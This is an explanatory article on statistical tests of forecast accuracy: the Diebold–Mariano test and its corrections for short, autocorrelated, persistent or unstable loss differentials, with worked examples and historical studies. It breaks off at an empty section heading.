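# Comparing forecast accuracy: the Diebold–Mariano test and the ENC-NEW test for nested models

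## What does it mean for one forecast to be more accurate than another?

Forecast evaluation is the part of statistics and econometrics that studies how closely predictions match what later happens, often by comparing forecasts. A central bank may have two forecasts of next year's inflation, one from a survey and one from a statistical model, and want to know which to rely on. An economist may want to know whether unemployment figures help predict inflation at all, and so compare forecasts made with and without them. Over any stretch of past data, one set of forecasts will almost certainly have come closer on average, but the gap may be luck. Two well-known tests help tell luck from a real difference. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the Diebold–Mariano test in 1995, and Todd Clark and Michael McCracken built the ENC-NEW test for the case where one model is the other plus extra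 predictors.

### Errors and losses

A forecast predicts a target, which is a value y that nobody knows yet. The forecast's horizon is the number of periods between the date of the forecast and the date of the target. The forecast error e is the actual value of y minus the forecast. If inflation turns out to be 3.1 per cent and the forecast was 2.5 per cent, the error is 0.6 percentage points.

Errors of opposite sign cancel in an average, so a comparison needs a loss function, a rule L(e) that assigns a penalty to each error. Under squared loss, L(e) = e², a miss of two points counts four times as much as a miss of one, and under absolute loss it counts twice as much. The choice of loss function can change which forecast ranks as more accurate. Suppose forecast A is off by one point in every period, while forecast B is exact in four periods out of five and off by three points in the fifth.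 B has the lower average absolute error (0.6 against 1), but A has the lower average squared error (1 against 1.8).

The mean squared forecast error (MSE, also written MSPE or MSFE) is the average of the squared errors. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the units of the target. The sample MSE is calculated from past forecasts and outcomes, while the expected, or population, MSE is the average we would get if the same process continued indefinitely. We need the expected MSE to decide which forecast to trust next year, but we only have the sample MSE.

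### Chance and the null hypothesis

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, gives an example with two series of US inflation forecasts, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. In the sample, the survey has an MSE of 1.80 and the bond market an MSE of 1.92. One of them would have the lower sample MSE even if their expected MSEs were identical, so the difference does not show whether the survey is "truly superior or merely lucky".

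To judge the gap, we also need to know how much it varies from period to period. The loss differential, d, is the loss of forecast 1 minus the loss of forecast 2 in one period. With the survey as forecast 1, the average of d is 1.80 − 1.92 = −0.12. As an illustration, if the sample covers 36 quarters, d is independent from one quarter to the next, and d has a standard deviation of 1.2, then its average has a standard error of 1.2/√36 = 0.2, and a gap of 0.12 is unremarkable. If the standard deviation is instead 0.24, the standard error is 0.04 and the gap is three standard errors from zero. The smaller standard deviation is plausible because two forecasters who work from much the same information tend to miss in the same quarters. Their losses then rise and fall together, so d stays small even when both losses are large.

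A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the researcher provisionally accepts to see how badly the data fit it. Here the null hypothesis is that the two forecasts have equal expected loss, so the expected value of d is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is about 0.55 in the first illustration and about 0.003 in the second. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level they fixed beforehand, often 5 per cent. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a large one doesn't establish that two forecasts are equally good. With a standard error of 0.2, the survey could be better by a fair margin without the difference being detectable in 36 quarters of data. The Diebold–Mariano test is essentially the same calculation, with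 a standard error that allows for dependence between one period's d and the next.

Econometricians judge a test by its size and its power. Size is how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis. A test at the 5 per cent level should reject a true null 5 per cent of the time. If it rejects 15 per cent of the time, its p-values are too small and some of its apparent findings are noise. Power is how often the test rejects a false null hypothesis. Econometricians often estimate both by simulation, generating thousands of artificial data sets in which they know whether the null is true, running the test on each, and counting the rejections.

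### Why a better fit can mean worse forecasts

Many comparisons set a simple model against an elaboration of it. A common simple model is an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past:

yₜ₊₁ = a + b yₜ + uₜ₊₁

Here u is the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained. Adding one predictor x, say the unemployment rate, gives

yₜ₊₁ = a + b yₜ + c xₜ + uₜ₊₁

If c is zero, the second equation becomes the first. Models related in this way are called nested. The autoregression is the small model, and the version with x is the large model. We write k2 for the number of extra predictors in the large model, which is 1 here but would be 3 with three past values of unemployment instead of one. The variable x has predictive content if it contains information about future y that is not already in the small model, which here means that c is not zero.

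Least squares, the usual way to estimate such equations, picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors over the sample. Because the large model includes the small one as the case c = 0, it can never fit the sample worse, and in practice it nearly always fits a little better, even if x is a column of random numbers. This is in-sample fit, where the same data are used to estimate the model and to score it. In out-of-sample forecasting, the coefficients are estimated from data that precede the outcomes used for scoring, so the large model can have larger errors than the small one.

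In a simple case, we can calculate how much accuracy is lost by estimating c. Suppose a and b are known to be zero, so the small model always predicts zero and the large model predicts ĉx, where ĉ is an estimate of c from R observations. Let x have mean zero and variance v, and let u have variance σ². The small model omits cx, so its expected MSE is σ² + c²v. The large model includes x, but the error in ĉ has a variance of roughly σ²/(Rv), so the model's expected MSE is roughly σ² + σ²/R. The large model therefore forecasts better only if c²v is greater than σ²/R.

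If σ² = 1, c²v = 0.01 and R = 50, the small model has an expected MSE of 1.01 and the large one 1.02, even though the extra predictor has real predictive power. Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, note that in nested models generally, imprecise estimates can push the MSE of a true, larger model above that of the smaller one. With a useless predictor (c = 0), the large model's in-sample MSE is too low by about 0.02 on average, and its out-of-sample MSE is higher than the small model's by about the same amount.

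### Where the practice came from

In an early real case, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980, *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*) studied whether advertising drives consumer spending in the United States or the other way round. They used Granger's definition of causality, under which Y causes X if the best forecast of X from the past of both series has a lower expected MSE than the best forecast from the past of X alone. They argued that because this definition concerns forecasting, the test should too. Their second reason for testing forecasts was that building a model usually means trying many versions, so a good fit to the data used to choose among them partly reflects that search.

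They had 80 quarters of data, from 1956 to 1975. They built their models on the first 60 and kept the last 20 for scoring forecasts. In one experiment, they removed from each series what its own past could predict, then added past advertising to the equation for spending on goods. The in-sample error variance fell by 13 per cent, from 245 to 213 (in millionths, on a logarithmic scale), but the MSE of the forecasts for the last 20 quarters rose by 11 per cent, from 261 to 290.

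In the opposite direction, including past consumption cut the MSE of advertising forecasts by about 26 per cent, from 722 to 533. Ashley and colleagues' test showed only that the p-value was below 0.092, so they could reject the null hypothesis at the 10 per cent level but could not tell whether to reject it at the 5 per cent level. They called this "hardly overwhelming evidence" and wrote that, with hindsight, they would probably have divided the data more evenly.

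Every such exercise requires a choice about how to divide the data. In the standard notation, R is the number of observations used for the first estimate and P is the number of forecasts evaluated, so here R = 60 and P = 20. The symbol π is the limit of P/R as both numbers grow without bound. Theorists use it to work out how a test statistic behaves in large samples. A real data set has no such limit, so applications use P/R instead, which here is one third. A larger P gives more evidence about accuracy, while a larger R gives better estimates and probably better forecasts. Clark and McCracken found little in the literature on the best split.

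There are also three standard ways to keep the coefficients up to date:

- Under the fixed scheme, the forecaster estimates the coefficients once, on the first R observations, and uses them for every forecast.
- Under the recursive scheme, the forecaster re-estimates them before each forecast on all the data to date, so the sample grows.
- Under the rolling scheme, the forecaster re-estimates them each time on the most recent R observations only.

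Ashley and his co-authors used the fixed scheme and mentioned re-estimation as a more expensive alternative.

It was a study of exchange rates that made such comparisons common, according to Clark and McCracken (1999), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, took the leading economic models of the dollar's exchange rate and compared them with a random walk, which amounts to forecasting that the rate will stay where it is. Their data ran from March 1973 to June 1981. They made their first forecasts from November 1976, at horizons of one to twelve months, then added each new month's data and estimated again. (They called these "rolling regressions", but a sample that grows in this way is recursive in the present vocabulary.)

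They also gave the economic models a large advantage by supplying the actual later values of money supplies, interest rates and the other predictors. In the main comparison, no model had a lower RMSE than the random walk at any horizon. Some variants beat it for a particular currency and horizon, mostly by small margins. The random walk was not a good forecast either, with an RMSE for the yen of 3.7 per cent at one month and 18.3 per cent at twelve months.

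Meese and Rogoff ran no formal significance test. They reasoned that if the random walk nearly always has the lowest RMSE, nobody can say that the other models are significantly better. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the random walk is significantly better than the other models, a question they left open. Their later paper *Was it Real?* added a formal test and found that the models did somewhat less badly in the Reagan years.

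Estimation error is unlikely to explain why the models lost to the no-change forecast. The no-change forecast has no coefficients to estimate, so it avoids the error that σ²/R measures, and a model based on a sound theory could lose to it because its coefficients were poorly estimated. *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), a companion chapter by Meese and Rogoff, tested this explanation by setting the main coefficients to a wide range of values drawn from theory and earlier studies instead of estimating them. The models still performed poorly at horizons of up to twelve months.

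### Forecasts, methods and models

"The large model is more accurate" can be a claim about any of three things, and the exchange-rate episode shows why it matters which.

A forecast is a recorded number, so anyone can score a series of forecasts against outcomes without knowing how they were produced. Some forecasts, such as those taken from surveys or bond prices, may not come from a model at all. Diebold insists that his test is for comparing forecasts, and complains that much of the later literature has used it to compare models.

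A forecasting method, a term from Giacomini and White's *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003), is a model together with the procedure for estimating it and the choice of data for the estimation. For example, an autoregression estimated on the last 40 quarters is a different method from the same autoregression estimated on all quarters since 1960. Giacomini and White point out that a method can be bad even when its model is good, if the model's coefficients are poorly estimated or change over time.

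We can also compare models at their true parameter values, using the forecasts they would give if we knew a, b and c exactly. Nobody ever observes these forecasts. The simplified example above, with σ² = 1 and c²v = 0.01, shows how the ranking depends on what we compare.

| What is compared | Expected MSE, small model | Expected MSE, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Models at true parameter values | 1.01 | 1.00 |
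| Methods, R = 200 | 1.01 | 1.005 |
| Methods, R = 100 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Methods, R = 50 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

The large model is the better model at every sample size, but when it is estimated from 50 observations it is the worse forecasting method. A record of 20 forecasts could easily favour either model.

Each comparison has its own null hypothesis. The population null is that the extra predictors have true coefficients of zero. The finite-sample null is that the two forecasts are equally accurate when their coefficients are estimated on the sample actually used. Either can hold while the other fails. In the row for R = 100, the methods are equally accurate although c is not zero. If c were zero, the population null would be true, but the large model would still forecast slightly worse at any finite R because estimating the unneeded coefficient adds error.

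Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, make the same distinction among existing tests. Some tests take the observed forecasts as given and so evaluate the whole method. Others correct for estimation error and so come closer to evaluating the model. To make that correction, a researcher must know the model, the estimator and the estimation sample, which outside forecasters seldom disclose. A researcher with the survey and bond forecasts of inflation can therefore compare only the forecasts themselves. ENC-NEW is for a researcher who has both equations and wants to know whether c is zero.

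## How does the Diebold–Mariano test work?

Diebold recalls writing the paper on the test with Mariano in the summer of 1991, while visiting the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The first version, Diebold and Mariano's *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (1991), was subtitled *An Asymptotic Test*, meaning that the test's p-values become exact only as the number of forecasts approaches infinity. *Econometrica* rejected the paper after a long delay, with a quarter-page report whose writer could not see why anyone would care about the subject. The *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics* published it in 1995 and reprinted it in 2002 as one of the ten most influential papers of the journal's first twenty years.

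Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, trace the Diebold–Mariano test to earlier tests of equal accuracy, including work by Clive Granger and Paul Newbold and the formal test in Meese and Rogoff's *Was it Real?*. Those tests use the identity e₁² − e₂² = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the errors of the two forecasts. If both forecasts are unbiased, they have equal expected MSE exactly when the difference and the sum of their errors are uncorrelated, so a researcher can test that correlation instead. This works only for squared loss. Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, directly test the loss differential, which is the difference between the two forecasts' losses. Their test therefore allows almost any loss function, and the errors can be biased, non-normal, and correlated both over time and with each other.

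### From losses to a test statistic

Suppose we have P pairs of forecasts, each made h periods ahead, and the P outcomes. We choose a loss function L, calculate the loss differential for each period, and take the average:

dₜ = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ)

d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_P)/P

To judge whether d̄ is far from zero, its expected value under the null hypothesis, we need its standard error. If the values of d were independent, the variance of their mean would be γ₀/P, where γ₀ is the variance of d. If they are correlated over time, we also need the autocovariances, where γⱼ is the covariance between d in one period and d in the period j steps later. The variance of a sum includes the covariance of each pair of terms twice, which explains the 2 in the formula:

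long-run variance = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

The standard error of d̄ is the square root of the long-run variance divided by P, and the test statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(long-run variance / P)

When the null hypothesis is true and P is large, DM has approximately a standard normal distribution, so it lies outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 per cent of the time. A test at the 5 per cent level therefore rejects the null hypothesis when DM is outside that range.

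We have to estimate the autocovariances from the sample, and we can't use all of them because those at long lags are estimated from too few pairs. Among 100 forecasts, for example, only one pair is 99 periods apart. Diebold and Mariano used the forecast horizon to choose the longest lag to include.

### Why errors overlap

Suppose a forecaster predicts inflation two quarters ahead. At the end of March she predicts the third quarter, and at the end of June she predicts the fourth. If oil prices jump in August, neither forecast allows for it, and both are likely to be too low. At the end of September, she can account for the jump when she predicts the first quarter of the next year.

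Diebold and Lopez derive the general result by writing the target as its mean plus a weighted sum of current and past shocks, which are uncorrelated with one another:

yₜ = μ + εₜ + b₁εₜ₋₁ + b₂εₜ₋₂ + …

The best linear forecast uses every shock up to the date of the forecast, so its error consists of the h shocks that arrive afterwards. With h = 2, the error for period t+2 is εₜ₊₂ + b₁εₜ₊₁, and the next error is εₜ₊₃ + b₁εₜ₊₂. Both contain εₜ₊₂, so their covariance is b₁ times the variance of the shocks. Errors two or more periods apart share no shocks. In general, the errors of an optimal h-step forecast are autocorrelated only up to lag h−1, so one-step errors are uncorrelated.

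Diebold and Mariano therefore estimated the long-run variance from γ₀ and the first h−1 autocovariances. The rule is only approximate for d, because real forecasts are seldom optimal and even uncorrelated shocks can come in calm and turbulent spells, which makes squared errors correlated at longer lags. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, note that Diebold and Mariano checked the rule against the data in their own application. Sometimes d has less autocorrelation than the rule allows for. Diebold and Lopez point out that the overlap affects both sets of errors, so its effect may cancel when we subtract one loss from the other.

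### A worked example

We can apply the formula to Diebold's two inflation forecasts, the survey (MSE 1.80) and the bond market (MSE 1.92). The other figures are invented. Let P = 100 quarters and h = 2, and let d have a variance of 0.64 and a first autocovariance of 0.18. The long-run variance is then 0.64 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.00.

| | Allowing for autocorrelation | Ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of d | −0.12 | −0.12 |
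| Variance used | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Statistic | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The statistic is negative because the survey is forecast 1 and has the lower average loss. It would be 1.2 if the bond market were forecast 1. The difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level in either column, but ignoring autocorrelation makes the evidence look stronger than it is. These 100 quarters estimate the mean of d only as precisely as 64 independent quarters would. Positive autocorrelation in d is typical of macroeconomic comparisons, according to *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026).

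Negative autocorrelation lowers the long-run variance, and sampling error can make its estimate negative, so that the statistic cannot be computed. With h = 2, this happens when the estimated first autocovariance is below minus half the estimated variance. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) found that negative estimates can occur often when forecasts look several steps ahead and the sample is small.

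### The test as a regression

The same statistic comes from a regression of d on a constant:

dₜ = μ + vₜ

The least-squares estimate of μ is d̄, and the t-statistic for μ = 0 is d̄ divided by its standard error. The ordinary standard error assumes that v is uncorrelated over time, and here is about 0.08. Most statistical software can also compute HAC standard errors, which remain valid in large samples when v is autocorrelated or its variance changes. A HAC standard error that uses γ₀ and γ₁ as above is 0.10, and dividing d̄ by it gives the Diebold–Mariano statistic.

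Programs weight the autocovariances differently. Many use Bartlett weights, which decline as the lag increases. Shin and Schor (2026) explain in *ForeComp*, a guide to their software for these tests, that such weights prevent a negative variance estimate. Giving the first autocovariance a weight of one half lowers the long-run variance in the example to 0.82 and changes the statistic to −1.33. Anyone reporting a Diebold–Mariano test should therefore name the variance estimator they used.

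A researcher can also add variables to the regression, such as an indicator for recessions, to see whether relative accuracy depends on economic conditions.

### Assumption DM

Diebold uses the name "Assumption DM" for the conditions that the test places on d:

- The expected value of dₜ is the same number μ in every period.
- The covariance between dₜ and dₜ₋τ depends on the gap τ but not on the date t.
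- The variance of dₜ is finite and greater than zero.

A series that meets these conditions is covariance stationary. Under the null hypothesis, μ = 0 as well. The conditions apply to d, not to the target, so inflation can have a trend or a change of regime as long as d does not.

The assumption of a constant mean fails if, for example, the survey was more accurate in the 1990s and the bond market was more accurate in the 2010s. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu studied the null hypothesis that two forecasts are equally accurate on average over such a period. They found that the usual estimate of the long-run variance then grows without bound, because it treats shifts in the mean as noise. In large samples the test almost never rejects a true null, and it can have less power to detect small differences. The test also requires a positive variance, which excludes forecasts that are always identical,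 because d is then zero in every period and the statistic is zero divided by zero.

Diebold writes that the test requires only covariance stationarity. This slightly understates the requirements, because the normal approximation also needs the autocovariances to decay fast enough for the long-run variance to be finite. Diebold and Lopez include this condition when they describe d as a "short-memory" series.

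Diebold gives four arguments for assuming covariance stationarity. He concedes that no economic series is exactly covariance stationary, but thinks the assumption may often be close enough to be useful. He also argues that forecasters try to remove any predictable pattern from their errors. If they succeed, the errors are stationary, and if they partly fail, the errors will probably be somewhat autocorrelated rather than drift indefinitely.

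The argument about forecasters' efforts is reasonable for professionals, but it does not apply to naive benchmarks that nobody adjusts. Coroneo and Iacone compared an autoregression for euro-area inflation with a constant forecast of 2 per cent. The benchmark's errors were highly persistent, and so was the loss differential, d. The test failed to reject equal accuracy even at short horizons, where the benchmark was less accurate.

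Another of Diebold's arguments is that non-stationary components may cancel. Forecasters share much of their information, so their losses may contain a common component x that wanders without returning to any fixed level:

L(e₁) = x + ε₁ and L(e₂) = x + ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are stationary. Neither loss is stationary, but d = ε₁ − ε₂ is. The cancellation depends on x having the same weight in both losses. It is incomplete if the common component is in the errors instead. With e₁ = s + u₁ and e₂ = s + u₂, squared loss gives

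d = u₁² − u₂² + 2s(u₁ − u₂)

The s² terms cancel but the last term does not, so d becomes more variable as s moves away from zero.

Diebold considers the most important argument to be that researchers can check the assumption. They can plot d, examine its autocorrelations, and test it for trends, breaks and unit roots (a unit root makes a series wander as x does above). This is good advice, but with 20 or 40 forecasts these checks will probably detect only large departures from the assumption.

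### How the choice of loss changes the answer

Changing the loss function can reverse the test's result. In the earlier example, forecast A is always off by one point, while forecast B is off by three points in one period out of five and otherwise exact. Suppose there are 100 periods, B's 20 misses fall at random, and d is A's loss minus B's. Under absolute loss, d is 1 in 80 periods and −2 in the other 20. Its mean is 0.4 and its standard deviation is 1.2, so the statistic is 0.4/0.12 = 3.3. Under squared loss, d is 1 in 80 periods and −8 in the other 20. Its mean is −0.8 and its standard deviation is 3.6, so the statistic is −0.8/0.36 = −2.2. At the 5 per cent level, the test rejects equal accuracy in favour of B under absolute loss and in favour of A under squared loss.

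Both results are correct, because they answer different questions. Diebold and Lopez argue that the loss function should come from the decision the forecast serves. An electricity company that pays more for a shortage than for a surplus should penalize low forecasts of demand more than high ones. The comparison also depends on whether the forecaster is aiming for the mean or the median of the possible outcomes. The mean minimizes expected squared loss and the median minimizes expected absolute loss, so a good forecast of the median can do badly under squared loss. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) criticizes econometricians for often leaving it unclear whether a forecast is supposed to be a mean or a median.

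### One-sided and two-sided tests

A two-sided test can detect a difference in either direction. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) uses this version because neither forecast has to be the benchmark. After a rejection, the sign of the statistic indicates which forecast has the lower expected loss. The sign is rarely wrong unless the true difference is very small. If the survey's true advantage were 0.12 and the standard error 0.10, the test would reject in favour of the bond market in fewer than one in a thousand samples.

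A one-sided test can detect a difference in only one direction. At the 5 per cent level the threshold falls from 1.96 to 1.645, and a result in the expected direction has half the two-sided p-value, or about 0.115 for the survey. *The role of the information set for forecasting* recommends the one-sided version for measuring the benefit of extra information, since more information cannot make an optimal forecast worse. The researcher has to choose the direction before seeing the results. Choosing it afterwards to favour whichever forecast did better raises the chance of rejecting a true null from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

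### Why non-rejection does not show equality

In the worked example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected value of d is −0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or about −0.32 to 0.08. The data are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a survey advantage more than twice as large as the observed one.

The test also has little power in this example. If the true difference were 0.12, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level would detect it in about 22 per cent of samples of this size. Raising that figure to 80 per cent would take about 545 quarters, or 136 years, of data.

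The same problem arises with real forecasts. Shin and Schor replicated an earlier evaluation of how well the Survey of Professional Forecasters predicted US output growth from 1985 to 2007, using about 90 quarters of data. For the current quarter, the survey's RMSE was 19 per cent lower than an autoregression's, with a p-value of 0.02. One quarter ahead, it was 7.5 per cent lower, with a p-value of 0.44. The second result is weak evidence that the survey is more accurate, but a user with no other information would still do better to choose it.

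A few very large gains can also leave the statistic small. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* points out that unusually good and bad periods both raise the long-run variance. If two forecasts tie in every period except one, the statistic is about 1 in absolute value, however large the gain in that one period. A model whose only advantage was predicting one financial crisis could never pass the test on that record, even if the forecast was very valuable.

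### Exact tests for short records

Diebold and Mariano also proposed tests that do not rely on a large sample. The sign test counts the periods in which d is positive. If d is independent over time and has a median of zero, the count has the same distribution as the number of heads in P tosses of a fair coin. If d is positive in seven of eight periods, the two-sided p-value is 18/256, or about 0.07.

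The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences. It ranks the absolute values of d from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the single negative value among the eight is the smallest in absolute value, the sum is 35 out of a possible 36 and the p-value is 4/256, or 0.016. This test can be more powerful than the sign test, but it requires the distribution of d to be symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis.

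Unlike the main test, the sign test has the null hypothesis that each forecast is equally likely to have the smaller loss in a given period, regardless of the size of the losses. In the comparison of A and B, B is closer in 80 of the 100 periods, so the sign test strongly favours B even under squared loss, where B has the higher average loss. When the distribution of d is symmetric, its mean and median are equal, and this conflict disappears.

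Both exact tests require independence, which overlapping forecasts usually violate. For h = 2, Diebold and Lopez separate the odd-numbered periods from the even-numbered ones, so that no two forecasts in the same group overlap. The researcher tests each group at the 2.5 per cent level and rejects the null hypothesis if either test rejects. This keeps the overall size at or below 5 per cent but reduces power, because each test uses only half the data.

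Diebold and Mariano used simulations to examine how their tests perform in samples of realistic length. Coroneo and Iacone cite the 1995 article as finding that the main test can have poor size in small samples when researchers compare its statistic with the standard normal distribution. Later corrections address this problem.

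## When can the Diebold–Mariano p-value be wrong?

A Diebold–Mariano p-value is correct only if the statistic has a standard normal distribution when the two forecasts are equally accurate. With few forecasts, or with an awkward loss differential d, the true distribution can be very different, and a test at the 5 per cent level may reject a true null hypothesis 15 or even 70 per cent of the time. These problems can affect any pair of forecasts, including those from two surveys, and nested models add another problem.

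### Short records

The statistic divides d̄ by an estimated standard error, and in a short sample that estimate is often too small. Estimated autocovariances use deviations from the sample mean d̄ instead of the true mean, which makes them too low on average. They are also noisy, and this noise in the denominator makes extreme values of the statistic more common than under a normal distribution.

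Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997) proposed a correction for each problem. They multiply the statistic by

√( [P + 1 − 2h + h(h−1)/P] / P )

and compare the result with a Student t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. In the earlier example of two inflation forecasts, with P = 100 and h = 2, the factor is 0.985. The statistic shrinks from 1.2 to 1.18 in absolute value and the p-value rises from 0.23 to 0.24. The correction matters more when forecasts are few and look far ahead. With P = 20 and h = 4 the factor is 0.82 and the t threshold is 2.09, so the uncorrected statistic has to exceed 2.54 instead of 1.96.

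If the variance estimate is negative, there is no statistic to correct. Even when there is one, the correction may only partly repair the test. Shin and Schor simulated a contest between a forecast of zero and a rolling average of past values, with the target's mean set so that both had the same expected squared loss. With 75 forecasts made 12 periods ahead, the original test rejected equal accuracy in 16.0 per cent of samples and the corrected test in 10.8 per cent. (One period ahead, the original test was fine, at 4.7 per cent.)

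In that design, d is autocorrelated well beyond lag h−1, the last lag that the original test includes. But the rates were almost the same, at 15.5 and 10.3 per cent, in a second design where the autocorrelation stops at that lag. So the main problem is probably that 75 observations are too few to estimate eleven autocovariances well, rather than the choice of lags.

### Critical values for a noisy variance estimate

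The usual large-sample argument assumes that the number of lags becomes negligible relative to P as P grows. The estimated long-run variance then converges to its true value, so the researcher can treat it as known. Fixed-smoothing asymptotics drops this assumption. In its "fixed-b" version, the bandwidth M, which controls how many lags enter the estimate, stays a constant fraction b of P as P grows. The variance estimate therefore remains random even in the limit, and the critical values account for that randomness.

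With Bartlett weights, which give the autocovariance at lag j a weight of 1 − j/M, the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level is approximately

1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³

The fixed-b critical value is 2.26 when M is a tenth of P. In the first of Shin and Schor's designs, again with 75 forecasts 12 periods ahead, a test using a Bartlett statistic with a large bandwidth rejected 11.8 per cent of the time with the normal critical value and 5.2 per cent with the fixed-b value. Both tests use the same statistic, so the improvement comes entirely from the critical value.

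The improvement did not reduce power. When Shin and Schor reset every test's threshold to give a size of exactly 5 per cent, the fixed-b test detected real differences at least as often as the original. But both tests had low power, below 13 per cent with 75 forecasts.

### One data set, several verdicts

Shin and Schor also applied the tests to 40 quarters of US data, from 2007 to 2016. They compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters' prediction of current-quarter output growth with a no-change forecast. The critical values below come from the distribution each test uses.

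| Version of the test | Statistic | 5% critical value | Rejects equal accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no autocovariances | 2.79 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Original with the 1997 correction | 2.76 | 2.02 | Yes |
| Bartlett, M = 4, normal critical value | 2.24 | 1.96 | Yes |
| Bartlett, M = 9, fixed-b critical value | 2.26 | 2.64 | No |
| Variance from the three slowest cycles in d | 1.98 | 2.45 | No |
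| t-test on the averages of five blocks | 2.15 | 2.78 | No |

Allowing for autocorrelation lowers the statistic from 2.79 to about 2.25, and the higher critical values make rejection harder still. With M = 4 the fixed-b critical value is 2.26, so the statistic of 2.24 in the third row would fall just below it. Across all bandwidths, the fixed-b test rejects only for M = 1, 2 or 3.

When the versions disagree like this, Shin and Schor recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing results, which is sensible. The survey's advantage over the no-change forecast is still very likely real, although 40 quarters are too few to establish it at the 5 per cent level. With M = 6, the fixed-b test rejects equal accuracy at the 10 per cent level. Over the 120 quarters from 1987 to 2016, the original statistic is 4.85 and the version based on slow cycles is 5.21.

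Their software plots the test result against the bandwidth M, which shows how much the result depends on M. For forecasts of unemployment four quarters ahead from 1987 to 1996, the test rejects at every bandwidth, so the choice of M doesn't affect the conclusion.

### Persistent loss differentials

In a 2020 paper, Coroneo and Iacone showed that fixed-smoothing critical values can restore the correct size when the autocorrelation in d is weak. When it is strong, the standard error can still be much too small. Suppose each value of d is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise. The long-run variance is then (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 19 times the ordinary variance. With 50 forecasts and M = 7, the Bartlett formula gives only about 5.6 times the ordinary variance, even if every autocovariance in it is exactly right, so the standard error is about half what it should be.

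Coroneo and Iacone measured the damage with a target equal to a constant, plus the previous value of a predictor x, plus noise. Forecast 1 uses x but omits the constant, and forecast 2 uses the constant but omits x. The predictor follows an autoregression with coefficient φ, and a φ close to 1 makes d persistent. They set the constant so that the forecasts were equally accurate, or so that forecast 1 had an MSE lower by 1, and drew 10,000 samples for each case. These are the rejection rates for 50 forecasts with M = 7 and fixed-b critical values:

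| φ | Forecasts equally accurate | Forecast 1 more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 48.2% |
| 0.8 | 11.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.9 | 22.9% | 15.7% |
| 0.95 | 38.0% | 34.3% |

When φ is 0.8 or higher, the test rejects less often when forecast 1 is better than when the two are equal, so a rejection is not evidence of a difference. Some of the loss of power comes from the design, because x becomes more variable as φ rises and an MSE gap of 1 becomes small relative to the noise. This does not explain the false rejections. Doubling the sample to 100 forecasts only lowers the false rejection rate at φ = 0.95 from 38.0 to 30.9 per cent. Estimating the variance from the single slowest cycle in 50 observations lowers it to 18.4 per cent, but power at φ = 0 falls to 35.6 per cent.

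Their euro-area example, which compares an autoregression with a constant inflation forecast of 2 per cent, has the same problem. Two quarters ahead, the constant forecast had an MSE of 1.42 and the autoregression 0.35, yet the test rejected equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level for only five of the nine bandwidth choices they tried. The other four were the ones that cope best with persistence. A poor benchmark often has persistent errors, so it can be harder to show an advantage over a poor benchmark than over a good one.

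No version of the test solves this problem in samples of ordinary length. Coroneo and Iacone advise researchers to measure the dependence in d first and to distrust the p-value if that dependence is strong.

### Breaks in the mean

A shift in the mean of d makes the standard error too large, because the variance formula treats the shift as noise. Suppose d has a mean of 1 in the first 50 periods and 0 in the next 50, with independent noise of variance 1. Its overall mean is 0.5 and the noise gives d̄ a standard error of 0.1, so the statistic should be about 5. But the variance formula uses deviations from 0.5, which average 0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second. The product of deviations from two different periods in the same half therefore averages 0.25, however far apart the periods are, and the variance estimate grows with M. With M = 4 the estimated long-run variance is about 2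 instead of 1, and the statistic falls to about 3.6. With M = 13 the estimate is nearly 4 and the statistic is about 2.5, just above the fixed-b critical value of 2.35.

In *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, Casini, Deng and Perron (2021) derive this effect for a wide class of unstable series. The instability adds the same positive amount to the estimated autocovariance at every lag, so the distortion grows with the number of lags a test uses. Fixed-b tests, the standard remedy for autocorrelation, use many lags and therefore make the problem with breaks worse. Their critical values are also valid only for stationary series. In simulations with series whose persistence changed over time, a fixed-b test that used all the autocovariances rejected true null hypotheses far too rarely and lost much of its power.

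Casini and colleagues recommend a "double-kernel" estimator, which calculates autocovariances around the local mean within short stretches of the record and then averages them. In their simulations, a version that first filters out most of the autocorrelation had accurate size and good power. They acknowledge that smoothing over time as well as over lags can make the normal approximation less accurate when the null hypothesis is true. The estimator also needs enough data in each stretch, so many macroeconomic records are too short for it.

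### Heavy tails

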